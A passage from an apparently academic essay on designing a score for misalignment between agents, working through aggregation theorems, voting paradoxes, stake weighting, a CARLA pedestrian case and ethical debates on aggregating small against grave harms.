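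No sum over issue scores can register whether conflicts fall on the same pairs, and other ways of combining the issue scores do not help. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, proved a general result of this kind about poverty. Their input is a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as health or education, and each cell records how deprived that person is. An issues-first procedure, which they call "column-first", computes a figure for each column and then combines the figures. They showed that no such procedure has all three of these properties:

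- Swapping two people's entire rows changes nothing (anonymity).
- In at least one table, swapping two people's entries in a single column changes the result (non-invariance).
- The total rises whenever the figure for some column rises and none falls (positive responsiveness).

Their theorem does not apply directly to misalignment, where the entries belong to pairs of agents, but a similar argument works for the four agents. Suppose an issues-first score satisfies anonymity and positive responsiveness. In the first profile, nobody conflicts on the first issue, and the second issue sets agents 1 and 2 against 3 and 4. If agents 2 and 3 swap places, the second issue sets 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, and by anonymity the total stays the same. The second issue's own score must then be the same for both splits, because otherwise positive responsiveness would make one total higher. If the first issue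 in both profiles is replaced with one that sets 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, the two profiles still have identical issue scores, so they have identical totals. These profiles are the two cases above.

A score that gives 2/3 to both cases cannot show which is worse, and there are arguments for either answer. For poverty, Pattanaik and colleagues give the example of food and protection from the cold. Cold harms a malnourished person more than a well-fed one, so society is worse off when both deprivations fall on the same person. They find the intuition less clear where one lack does not aggravate the other. Conflicts between agents seem to work in a similar way. A customer and a retailer who clash only over household goods can still cooperate on food, and each can offer the other something in return for a concession. If they clash over everything, they have no such common ground. Measures of polarisation,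 which detect large opposed camps, also rate the first case as worse. But a manager who has to sort the four agents into two teams of two would prefer the first case, because both teams can work without any conflict, while every possible team in the second case has at least one.

### Agents first or issues first

The obvious remedy is to combine each agent's conflicts across issues before combining agents. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu regard this order as the conceptually sound one for poverty measurement in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework* (2003). They found that combining agents within each issue first is certain to give the same result only under "extremely stringent conditions".

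To measure misalignment, conflicts have to be added up by pair of agents, which preserves the difference between the two four-agent cases. Adding them up by single agent would erase that difference, as adding them up by issue does, because in both cases every agent has four conflicts out of a possible six, from three other agents on two issues.

Several poverty measures start with the person and can be adapted to pairs. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, count the dimensions in which a person is deprived and classify that person as poor only if the count reaches a cutoff. The counterpart for misalignment is the share of pairs that conflict on both issues. Another option is to average each pair's conflict values over the issues, square the result, and then average over pairs, which gives extra weight to pairs that conflict on more than one issue.

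| Score | Same camps | Crossing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over pairs and issues | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of pairs in conflict on both issues | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Average of squared pair averages | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The squaring has to come between the two averages. Squaring the conflict values first and then taking plain averages gives both cases a score of 0.67 again. *A Class of Association Sensitive Multidimensional Welfare Indices* (Seth, 2009) applies this idea to welfare, using one kind of average across each person's dimensions and another across people. If the two kinds of average are the same, such an index ignores how the dimensions are associated (*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*).

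However, the scores for the separate issues no longer add up to the total. With the squared averages, either issue would give 0.17 if nobody conflicted on the other. Together they give 0.67 for the same camps and 0.50 for the crossing lines. The remaining 0.33 or 0.17 comes from the overlap, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the issues.

A theorem shows that this trade-off is general. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, consider rankings of tables of numbers. They assume that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, and that raising any cell moves a table up. They then add two requirements. Improving a row, as judged by a fixed ranking of that row's possible contents, must always improve the table. The same must hold for columns. The only rankings that satisfy both requirements are those that add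 up a separate function of each cell,

$$\sum_i\sum_j V_{ij}(x_{ij}).$$

Li and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1948 result by the economist André Nataf. They add that anyone who wants interactions between cells can work row by row or column by column, but not both.

To apply this to misalignment, let each row be a pair of agents, each column an issue, and each cell the pair's conflict value on that issue. All stakes are 1, and tables ranked higher are more misaligned. If a score lets us judge each pair separately and each issue separately, it must rank profiles by a sum over cells. If it also satisfies anonymity and treats issues equally, it must apply the same function *V* to every cell. The pairwise conflict score uses *V*(*x*) = *x*. The two four-agent cases tie under any *V*, because each has eight cells at 1 and four at 0. A score that is sensitive to overlap must therefore give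 up judging pairs separately or judging issues separately.

Li and colleagues suggest keeping separate whatever is least likely to interact. For instance, they think separate treatment is easier to defend for different people than for one person at different times. By this reasoning, working pair by pair seems better when two agents can trade concessions across issues, because the interactions are then within a pair. But if agents form coalitions on an issue, conflicts between different pairs also interact, and the case for working pair by pair is weaker.

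Issues-first calculation has the practical advantage of working with limited data, and Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *The "Column-First" Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation*, attribute its popularity in applied work to this. If one survey covers health and another covers education, the data don't show whether the same people do badly in both. Pattanaik and colleagues name the United Nations Development Programme's Human Poverty Index as an influential issues-first measure, and recommend collecting data on all attributes for each person. Limited data can't justify issues-first calculation for the pairwise conflict score, because its input already lists every agent's goal on every issue.

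### Majorities on every issue

With plain averages, the order makes no difference. With majority votes it can reverse the result. In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a majority of voters can be on the losing side of a majority of votes. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate the paradox with five voters and three yes-or-no issues:

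| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" wins every issue by three votes to two. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three outcomes, so the package of three yeses would lose a vote against three noes.

Suppose that the five voters share an AI system, and that its developer wants to minimise misalignment. Most voters favour "yes" on each issue, so the AI system should take "yes" every time. Its average disagreement with a person is then 0.4, compared with 0.6 if it took "no" every time. If every stake is 1, the pairwise conflict score for all six agents is also lowest when the AI system takes "yes" on all three issues. But three of the five people still disagree with the AI system on most issues.

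| AI system's position | Average disagreement with a person | Pairwise conflict score | People who disagree on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0.40 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Yes, yes, no | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1 |
| No, no, no | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 |

Going against the majority on one issue raises both averages slightly, but cuts the number of people who mostly disagree with the AI system from three to one. The one remaining is voter 3, who disagrees with it on every issue. The headcount in the last column is the better warning if people can vote to replace the system, while the average is better if every conflict does about the same harm.

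A compromise of this kind always exists when the issues are equally important. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, proved that for *t* issues there is a position that differs from the majority on at most (*t* − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, and has no more opponents than supporters. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. Deciding whether some position even closer to the majority would survive a vote is NP-hard.

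Ostrogorski's paradox is a weaker version, in which the majority's package loses to some other package, though not necessarily to its exact opposite. If we add two issues to the table on which all five voters say yes, each of the first three voters agrees with three of the five majority outcomes, so Anscombe's paradox disappears. But those three would still prefer a package with "no" on the original issues and "yes" on the new ones, because each of them agrees with four of its five parts. Unanimous issues can thus make an AI system look acceptable to most people even though a majority would vote for a different one.

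Baharav and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether any package can survive every such challenge, even when all issues are equally important. A fast method that worked for every input would imply P = NP. They also identify a class of cases in which the majority's package never loses, and a computer can recognise these cases quickly. In each of them, the issues can be ordered, after rewording some as their negations, so that each voter's yeses all come at the beginning or all at the end. Few large groups are likely to qualify, because the chance that a random table has such an ordering tends to zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow.

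### Shared weights, personal weights and the three-fourths rule

Issues usually differ in importance, and Baharav and colleagues allow for this with either shared weights, which are the same for every voter, or personal weights, which can differ between voters. Each voter's personal weights add up to 1, whereas the stakes that Kierans and colleagues use have no fixed total.

Shared weights change little, since there is always a package that has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the majority on issues that carry more than half of the total weight.

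The results change a great deal when each person weights the issues differently. Suppose three people say yes on the first of two issues and give it a weight of 0.96, while four people say no and give it 0.54. All seven say yes on the second issue. Weighted by importance, the yes side wins the first issue by 2.88 to 2.16. But the four who say no give that issue more than half of their weight, so they oppose any package that includes a yes on it. Every package that survives a vote must therefore include a no on the first issue, against the weighted majority, even though the issue has 72% of the average weight. The example follows a construction by Baharav and colleagues, who show that this figure can be arbitrarily close to 100% with only two kinds of voter. The problem is smaller when no issue dominates. If no issue has more than 10% of the average weight, some package with no more opponents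 than supporters differs from the weighted majority only on issues that together have at most 55% of the average weight.

An AI system that joined these seven people would get no guidance from the pairwise conflict score on the first issue. The square root reduces the influence of large stakes, here by exactly enough to produce a tie, because 4 × √0.54 and 3 × √0.96 are both about 2.94.

With either kind of weights, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides hold on average at least three fourths of the weight. Baharav and colleagues obtain this condition by extending a rule that Carl Wagner published in 1983. With shared weights, a majority of at least three fourths on every issue also rules out Ostrogorski's paradox. In the five-voter table, each majority is only three fifths.

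The first part of the rule has a short proof. If a package has more opponents than supporters, then more than half of the people do not support it. Each of them disagrees with it on at least half of their weight, so average disagreement must exceed ½ × ½ = 0.25. The proof works for any position an AI system might take, including one that departs from the majority. So if the system's average disagreement with the people is 0.25 or less, its opponents do not outnumber its supporters. The threshold is almost exact. With 101 people and 101 equally important issues, 51 people could each disagree with the majority on 51 issues and the rest on none. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the issues, the majority's package would lose 51 to 50 with an average disagreement of only about 0.255.

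A pairwise conflict score of 0.25 does not guarantee this. If everyone's stakes are low, the score can be far below 0.25 even when the AI system conflicts with every person on every issue.

Another condition concerns pairs of voters instead of issues. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that rules out Anscombe's paradox if every pair of voters differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of equally important issues. We cannot confirm this condition from the separate issue scores, because it depends on how often the same two people disagree. The five-voter table fails the condition because voters 1 and 2 differ on two of the three issues.

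## Weighting issues by what is at stake

A quarrel over a playlist and a quarrel over who has to jump out of a car's way can have the same conflict value. Only the stakes distinguish them, so a score has to respond to stakes if a serious conflict is to count for more than a petty one. Monotonicity in stakes doesn't guarantee this, because a score that ignores stakes altogether never falls when a stake rises. Two stronger axioms are possible:

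- Strict sensitivity: if two agents conflict on an issue and one of them comes to care more about it, the score rises.
- One-sided sensitivity: a conflict adds something to the score whenever at least one of the two agents has a stake in the issue.

A score with strict sensitivity also has one-sided sensitivity, as long as no conflict can count negatively. The pairwise conflict score has neither property.

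### Caring about an issue and being harmed by it

How much an agent cares about an issue can differ a good deal from how much harm a conflict over it would do. Someone who doesn't know that an app sells their location data may have a stake of 0.1 in privacy, although the sale could help a stalker find their home. A football fan may have a stake of 1 in an assistant's match predictions and lose nothing when the predictions are wrong.

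In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) drew a similar distinction for moral theories. A standard for comparing an action's effects on different people is subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. Scanlon argued that subjective standards lead to strongly counterintuitive conclusions about whose claims are most urgent. People seem to use objective standards instead, but Scanlon found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

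What stakes measure affects which formula makes sense. A car that hits a pedestrian is dented at most, so if stakes measured harm, the car's stake would be close to 0. The geometric mean would then give almost no weight to a conflict that could kill someone. A score meant to measure harm would work better if it used the stake of whoever gets hurt, or a single number for the severity of each conflict.

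### Four ways to combine two stakes

If stakes measure caring, there are several ways to turn the stakes *u* and *v* of two agents into a weight for their conflict.

| Weight | Stakes of 0 and 1 | Two stakes of 0.5 | When a higher stake raises the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, √(*uv*) | 0 | 0.5 | If the other stake is above 0 |
| Arithmetic mean, (*u* + *v*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always |
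| Maximum | 1 | 0.5 | If it becomes the larger of the two |
| Product, *uv* | 0 | 0.25 | If the other stake is above 0 |

Under the geometric mean, an AI system with a stake of 0 has no misalignment with a person whose stake is 1, even when their goals are incompatible. Kierans and colleagues treat such an agent as having no goal, which is reasonable for a thermostat in a house where people argue about music. But under this convention an AI system with a stake of 0.0001 does have a goal, and its total conflict with the person gets a weight of only 0.01.

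The low weight is easier to defend when the agents are two people who talk to each other than when one is an AI system that damages something as a side effect of another task. A person who hardly cares about an issue loses little by giving way, so the conflict should be easy to settle. The AI system has no reason to give way unless someone has built it to detect the damage.

The geometric mean is better justified in indices of national wellbeing, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single zero sets the geometric mean to zero, so a country cannot make up for a complete failure in one area with success in another. With stakes, the same property gives the indifferent agent a veto, because a stake of zero sets the weight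 to zero. The geometric and arithmetic means both belong to the family ((*u*^*p* + *v*^*p*)/2)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and *p* approaching 0 gives the geometric mean. Any *p* above 0 removes the veto. With *p* = ½, for example, stakes of 0 and 1 give a weight of 0.25.

The maximum of the two stakes gives full weight to the agent who cares more but ignores the other agent. A feud between two people who both care intensely then counts no more than a conflict in which one side is indifferent. The product of the stakes has a clear meaning if each stake is the chance that an agent acts on its goal and the agents act independently. Multiplying the product by the conflict value then gives the chance that both act and clash. However, the product treats two agents who each care moderately as if neither cared much.

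The arithmetic mean is the only one of the four with strict sensitivity, and it seems the best default for a score that measures caring. However, it violates the scaling axiom that singled out the geometric mean.

### A vehicle and a pedestrian

The second case study by Kierans and colleagues uses a scenario from CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving software. An autonomous vehicle meets an unexpected pedestrian and must make an emergency manoeuvre. The issues are eight kinds of traffic event that CARLA penalises. Both agents want to avoid all of them but may conflict over how to do so. In the table, every conflict value is set to 1, the worst case, so the geometric mean of the stakes is also the score for the issue.

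| Event to avoid | Vehicle's stake | Pedestrian's stake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
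| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all eight | | | 0.21 |

Hitting the pedestrian scores 0.70 on its own, but averaging it with seven lesser issues lowers the pair's score to 0.21. In a population of 500 vehicles and 500 pedestrians, about half of all pairs are two agents of the same kind, which lowers the population's score to 0.11. Kierans and colleagues noticed that their simulated populations almost always scored low, and confirmed that low stakes were the cause by repeating the simulation with every stake at its maximum.

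The dilution remains under other ways of combining the stakes. The arithmetic mean gives the pair 0.26, the maximum 0.39 and the product 0.08, all far below the figure for hitting the pedestrian alone.

The case also casts doubt on monotonicity in stakes. Suppose the vehicle's stake in not hitting pedestrians drops from 0.50 to 0. The pair's misalignment score falls from 0.21 to 0.12, so a vehicle that doesn't care whether it hits people is scored as better aligned with them. The arithmetic mean also falls, from 0.26 to 0.23, and the maximum stays at 0.39. This happens because the vehicle's stake measures its concern for something that the pedestrian also wants. Monotonicity in stakes is reasonable when caring more means opposing the other agent more strongly, but not when it means trying harder to protect them.

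### Issues that nobody disputes

A null issue is one on which every conflict value is 0. Null-issue invariance requires that adding such an issue leave the score unchanged. The pairwise conflict score violates this axiom. In the family with the voice assistant, adding the kitchen timer, a null issue, halves the score from 0.23 to 0.12. Adding eight null issues to the vehicle case would likewise halve its score from 0.21 to 0.11.

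If every agreement counts as an issue, an analyst can bring the misalignment score as close to 0 as they like, because any two agents agree on an endless number of things. For example, neither the child nor the parent wants Alexa to order a thousand pizzas. This is a problem for the view that agreement should count, even though a couple who agree about money and children and differ only about music seem better aligned than a couple who differ about the only thing they have ever discussed.

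### Issues listed twice

Listing a disputed issue more than once also changes an average. Listing household goods twice raises the score in the shopping case from 0.26 to about 0.31, as splitting the issue in two did. Listing food twice instead lowers the score to 0.20. By repeating one issue or the other often enough, an analyst can get almost any score between 0.09 and 0.42.

Exact copies of an issue can share a single weight, but near-copies are harder to handle. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study near-copies in any finite set of items with a distance between every two. Their examples include the questions in voting advice apps, which match voters with parties. Weighting these questions is much like weighting a list of issues. They require that every item have a positive weight, that items in symmetric positions have equal weights, that weights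 change gradually as items move, and that adding a near-copy of an item hardly affect the weights of distant items.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it is too strong to also require a tight cluster of near-copies to keep the total weight of the item it replaced. Suppose a cluster of three items has half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. These weights stay the same however tight the cluster is, so almost identical items can have very different weights.

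Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any distance. It links all items closer together than a given radius and groups items with the same links into classes. Each class gets an equal share of the weight, which is divided among its items, and the results are averaged over a range of radii. Suppose kitchenware and decorations are 0.2 apart, both are 0.9 from food, and the radius runs evenly from 0 to 0.5. The three issues have equal weights for radii below 0.2, while for larger radii food has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. On average, food gets 0.43 and the others get 0.28 each. With these weights, the shopping case scores 0.28, between the 0.26 for one household issue and the 0.31 for two.

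Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the weight anyone can gain by adding near-copies. The limit depends on how far apart the copies are, but not on how many there are. Both papers leave open how to choose these distances. The method also does not address null issues, since an undisputed issue unlike all the others gets its own share of the weight, leaving less for the rest.

### Why no bounded sum ignores null issues

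Replacing the average with some other multiple of the sum does not help either. The following argument is not in Kierans and colleagues' paper. For a fixed population and *m* issues, let the score be

$$F = a_m\,(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_m).$$

Here $S_p \ge 0$ is the contribution of issue *p*, which depends only on the goals, conflict values and stakes on that issue and is 0 if nobody conflicts. The multiplier $a_m$ depends only on the number of issues. The pairwise conflict score has this form with $a_m = 1/m$. No score of this form has all three of these properties:

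- Adding a null issue changes nothing.
- A profile with one issue in full conflict has a positive score.
- The score stays below some fixed bound, whatever the number of issues.

Let *s* be the contribution of an issue in full conflict. With that issue alone, the score is $a_1 s$, which is positive. Adding *m* − 1 null issues makes it $a_m s$. Since null issues don't change the score, $a_m = a_1$ for every *m*. Replacing each null issue with another issue in full conflict that also contributes *s* makes the score $a_1 m s$, which exceeds any bound once *m* is large enough.

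### What each way out costs

The pairwise conflict score stays bounded, but null issues, in which nobody has a stake, dilute it. One alternative is to divide the weighted conflict by the sum of the weights instead of the number of issues. Null issues then have no effect, and minor issues have little. If the vehicle and the pedestrian conflicted only over hitting pedestrians, they would score 0.41 this way, compared with 0.09 under the plain average.

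But dividing by the total weight removes all information about how high the stakes are overall. If every conflict value is 1, the pair scores 1, even if driving speed is the only issue. Monotonicity in stakes also fails, as it did for the three agents in an ordinary weighted average. Null issues in which agents have stakes still lower the score. The only way to prevent this is to leave them out of the total, but that breaks monotonicity in conflict. For example, a pair that conflicts only over hitting pedestrians would score 1, and an additional conflict of 0.01 over red lights would lower the score to 0.85.

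Dropping the bound means using the plain sum, which gives 1.70 for the vehicle and pedestrian and 0.51 for the shopping case. With the sum, adding issues can never hide an existing conflict. Many useful measures, such as the number of road deaths, also have no upper limit. However, the vehicle case scores higher partly because it has eight issues instead of two, and duplicate issues distort the score more than they did with the bound. Listing household goods twice raises the shopping case from 0.51 to 0.94.

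If the list of issues is fixed, nobody can add null issues or duplicates, and the average and the sum differ only by a constant factor. But whoever writes the list decides which conflicts can count. An unforeseen conflict adds nothing to the score until someone revises the list, and revising it makes old and new scores hard to compare.

Issue scores can also be combined by a formula other than a plain sum. CARLA's leaderboard, which ranks self-driving software, has used two such formulas. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a drive starts with a factor of 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead sets the factor to 1/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the sum of the coefficients for all infractions. Both factors stay between 0 and 1, and kinds of infraction that don't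 occur have no effect. The counterparts for misalignment are 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)⋯(1 − *S*ₘ) and *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of the issue scores.

| Score | Hitting the pedestrian only | All eight issues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Plain sum | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Multiplied, as in version 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| *S*/(1 + *S*), as in version 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

In both bounded formulas, a conflict adds less when there are already many others. Under *S*/(1 + *S*), sums of 9 and 10 score 0.90 and 0.91, so removing a full conflict lowers the score by only about 0.01. In the multiplied version, one issue with a score of 1 raises the total to its maximum, and the other issues then have no effect.

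The shape of the formula also affects how participants try to game it. CARLA changed its formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to end a simulation early. The driving score is the share of the route completed times a penalty factor. The old formula multiplied the penalties for each infraction together, so for a vehicle that commits infractions at a steady rate, the factor eventually shrinks faster than the distance grows, and stopping partway can give the best score. Under the new formula, that vehicle's score keeps rising until the end of the route.

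### Who sets the stakes

Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's stakes in the table and derived the vehicle's from CARLA's penalties, so neither agent supplied its own. Each of the vehicle's stakes equals 1 minus the penalty coefficient in version 2.0, which means that the organisers of a software competition in effect set the vehicle's stake in not hitting people.

When these stakes are updated to version 2.1, the pair's score depends on how the coefficients are converted into stakes. The coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is now 1.0, and using the new coefficients directly as stakes raises the pair's score from 0.21 to 0.28. But a first collision with a pedestrian still halves the drive's score, because 1/(1 + 1.0) is 0.5, and the penalties for other first infractions are also close to the old ones. If the stakes are instead based on the share of the drive's score lost to each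 first infraction, the pair's score stays at 0.21.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues review several ways to set weights for wellbeing indices. Stakeholders can supply them in interviews, as a range instead of a single number, and a wide range then shows that people disagree about an issue's importance. Another method, benefit of the doubt, gives each country the weights that make its own score as high as possible, provided that no country scores above 1. Without further restrictions, a country can ignore whatever it does badly. A company that chose the stakes for its own product could do the same.

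Setting weights by asking people how important each issue is may also be a mistake. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange and does not measure importance. In the vehicle case, the weights imply that a fall of 0.1 in the conflict over hitting pedestrians makes up for a rise of 0.57 in the conflict over red lights. Someone who gave a stake of 0.99 to one issue and 0.05 to the other may not have meant to accept that exchange. Munda and Nardo recommend asking for the exchange rates directly, by adjusting one of two cases until people judge them equally good. They concede that this is much harder than asking about importance.

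### Exaggerated and understated stakes

Agents who supply their own stakes may have reason to misreport them. Suppose two people want opposite things from an AI system whose stake is 1, and the developer picks the side that gives the lower pairwise conflict score. The first person has a stake of 0.4 and the second 0.6. Siding with the second leaves a conflict with the first weighted √0.4, or 0.63, while siding with the first leaves a conflict with the second weighted √0.6, or 0.77, so the developer picks the second. If the first person reports a stake of 1, the developer picks the first instead. The second person then has the same reason to report 1, and the reported stakes no longer carry any information.

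A company that wants a low score has the opposite incentive. If the retailer reported stakes of 0 in household goods for itself and its recommender system, every pair on that issue would include an agent with no stake, and the score for the shopping case would fall from 0.26 to 0.04. With the maximum stake in each pair as the weight, the score would fall less, from 0.31 to 0.19, because the customer's stake would still count.

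No rule that uses reported stakes to make a choice fully avoids the problem of exaggeration. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, consider agents who privately know how much each of several options is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule picks an option based on their reports, without any payments. Kikuchi and Koriyama assume that every combination of values is possible, though some may be likelier than others. A rule is efficient if no other rule gives some agent a higher expected payoff without giving another a lower one. They prove that if an efficient rule makes honesty each agent's best response when the others are honest, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular agent's favourite.

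The proof first shows that every efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of the reported values. Unless one agent has all the weight, some agent has a positive weight of at most one half. That agent does better by reporting 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite, whatever their true values for those options.

The theorem concerns rules that choose between options. It therefore applies when a developer uses people's reports to choose an AI system's goals, but not when someone merely publishes a score. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows a related result, that any voting rule that rewards honesty and satisfies a continuity condition must use only the voters' rankings and therefore ignore stakes.

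### Stakes that add up to 1

If each agent's stakes had to add up to 1, no agent could claim to care intensely about everything. Kierans and colleagues dropped this rule because it made scores depend too much on the number of issues. If two agents disagree totally on *m* issues and divide their stakes equally, each issue gets a weight of 1/*m*, and the average over issues is also 1/*m*. The pair scores 1 with one issue, 0.5 with two and 0.125 with eight, although they disagree totally in every case.

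The fault comes from dividing by the number of issues twice, once in the stakes and once in the average. If the issue scores are summed instead, the two agents score 1 for any number of issues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed 1 for any two agents, and with total conflict it equals 1 exactly when both have the same priorities. The vehicle and the pedestrian would score 0.85. Listing an issue twice would also have no effect if every agent split its original stake equally between the copies. In experiments, however, people often give a topic more total weight when a questionnaire splits it into more parts.

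A fixed total has drawbacks too. Someone whose health, job and home are all at risk gets no more weight than someone with only trivial concerns. A null issue also lowers the score if agents care about it, because any stake they put on it leaves less for disputed issues. This gives them a new reason to misreport. For example, the child in the family can gain by claiming not to care about the timer and putting the whole stake on music.

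A stricter budget can remove most of the incentive to lie. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) consider many independent copies of the same decision and require each agent's reports to match the known frequencies of preferences. An agent expected to care strongly about a tenth of the decisions can claim to do so for only a tenth of them, and does best to choose the ones it does care strongly about. As the number of decisions grows, the losses caused by misreporting become negligible. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that one bound in the result was too tight, but confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero with a looser bound.

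This might work for an assistant that settles thousands of similar scheduling conflicts. But the eight traffic issues are distinct decisions, and nobody knows in advance how often a pedestrian should report a stake of 0.99.

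## Many small conflicts against one grave conflict

Suppose 1,000 people each have their own AI assistant, and a score covers only the conflict between each person and their assistant, with every stake at 1. In the first case, one assistant is in total conflict with its user and is emptying their savings account, while the other 999 serve their users perfectly, so the average conflict is 0.001. In the second case, every assistant's conflict with its user is 0.002, perhaps because its answers are slightly too long. The average is 0.002, so the second case counts as twice as bad. Fixing the list of issues prevents dilution by added undisputed issues, but it cannot prevent this result, because the 999 contented users are part of the population.

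Whether the ranking is wrong depends on what a conflict value means. If it is a probability, as Kierans and colleagues intend, a value of 0.002 for each of 1,000 pairs means two total conflicts on average, so the second case is worse. The ranking looks wrong only if conflict values measure severity, so that 0.002 means a trivial annoyance that everyone certainly has. The rest of the discussion assumes that values measure severity unless it mentions probabilities.

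### When numbers count

Philosophers ask the same question about harm. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, asks whether there is any number of people we should save from paralysis rather than one person from death, and whether there is any such number for migraines. Many people answer yes for paralysis and no for migraines.

Under an aggregation principle, the interests of many people can together outweigh those of one. The full form of the principle implies that enough trivial losses outweigh any loss, however grave. A non-aggregation principle forbids some of these trades. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man trapped under equipment in a television station is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching.

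### The theorem of Fleurbaey and Tungodden

It is hard to accept a little of both principles. The theorem that Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) concerns rankings of well-being distributions, which are lists with one number per person, where higher is better. No ranking satisfies all of these axioms:

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
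- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in A than in B, then A is better.
- Transfer principle: moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the recipient the better off of the two, does not make things worse.
- Replication invariance, in its form for rankings: copying everyone in A and B the same number of times does not change how the two compare.
- Minimal aggregation: for at least one population size, a small enough loss for one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough.
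- Minimal non-aggregation: a large enough gain for a very badly off person is worth a small enough loss for each of the best-off people, however many there are, as long as they remain very well off.

The aggregation axiom is much weaker than full aggregation, since it never requires anyone to bear a grave loss. Yet Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that anyone who accepts non-aggregation and replication invariance must give full priority to the worst off, even when a tiny gain for them means large losses for everyone else.

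In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne illustrate the proof with 500 people. They use a variant that needs neither weak Pareto nor the transfer principle, and in which non-aggregation covers every gain to the worst off, however small.

1. At the start, 100 people have a well-being of 0 and 400 have 200. Suppose that a gain of at least 2 for one of the worst off is worth a loss of 1 for each of the best off.
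2. Give one poor person 3 units and take 1 from each rich person. By non-aggregation, this is an improvement. Do the same for each of the other poor people in turn. After 100 improvements, the poor have 3 and the rich have 100.
3. Now take five people, one with 3 and four with 100. Suppose that in a group this small, a loss of less than 5 for one person is worth a gain of at least 50 for each of the others. Then it would be better if the one had 0 and the four had 200.
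4. Copy both five-person distributions 100 times. The better one becomes the start of the chain and the worse one becomes its end. By replication invariance, the start is better than the end, although every step was an improvement.

Replication invariance matters because it lets us copy the population until there are enough poor people. The rich have to lose 100 units in steps of 1. If a single poor person received the gain at every step, that person would end up with 300 units instead of 3. With 100 poor people, a different person can receive the gain at each step, so nobody gains more than 3.

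The transfer principle matters when non-aggregation covers only large gains. Suppose non-aggregation requires a gain of at least 6. Giving each poor person 6 would exceed the loss of less than 5 that the aggregation axiom allows, so the contradiction would disappear. But if one poor person receives 6 and passes 3 to another, both have 3. Fifty such steps bring all the poor to 3 and the rich to 150, and the contradiction returns.

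Philosophers can also avoid the impossibility by giving up consistency. In the complaint model of Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, we compare two options by asking who would have the strongest complaint about each. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this method satisfies the other conditions but can produce a cycle. If the strength of a complaint depends on square roots of well-being, ⟨1, 1, 15⟩ is better than ⟨1, 0, 17⟩, which is better than ⟨0, 0, 25⟩, which is better than ⟨1, 1, 15⟩. A misalignment score cannot avoid the impossibility this way, because ranking options by a number never produces a cycle.

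### A fixed number or a fixed share

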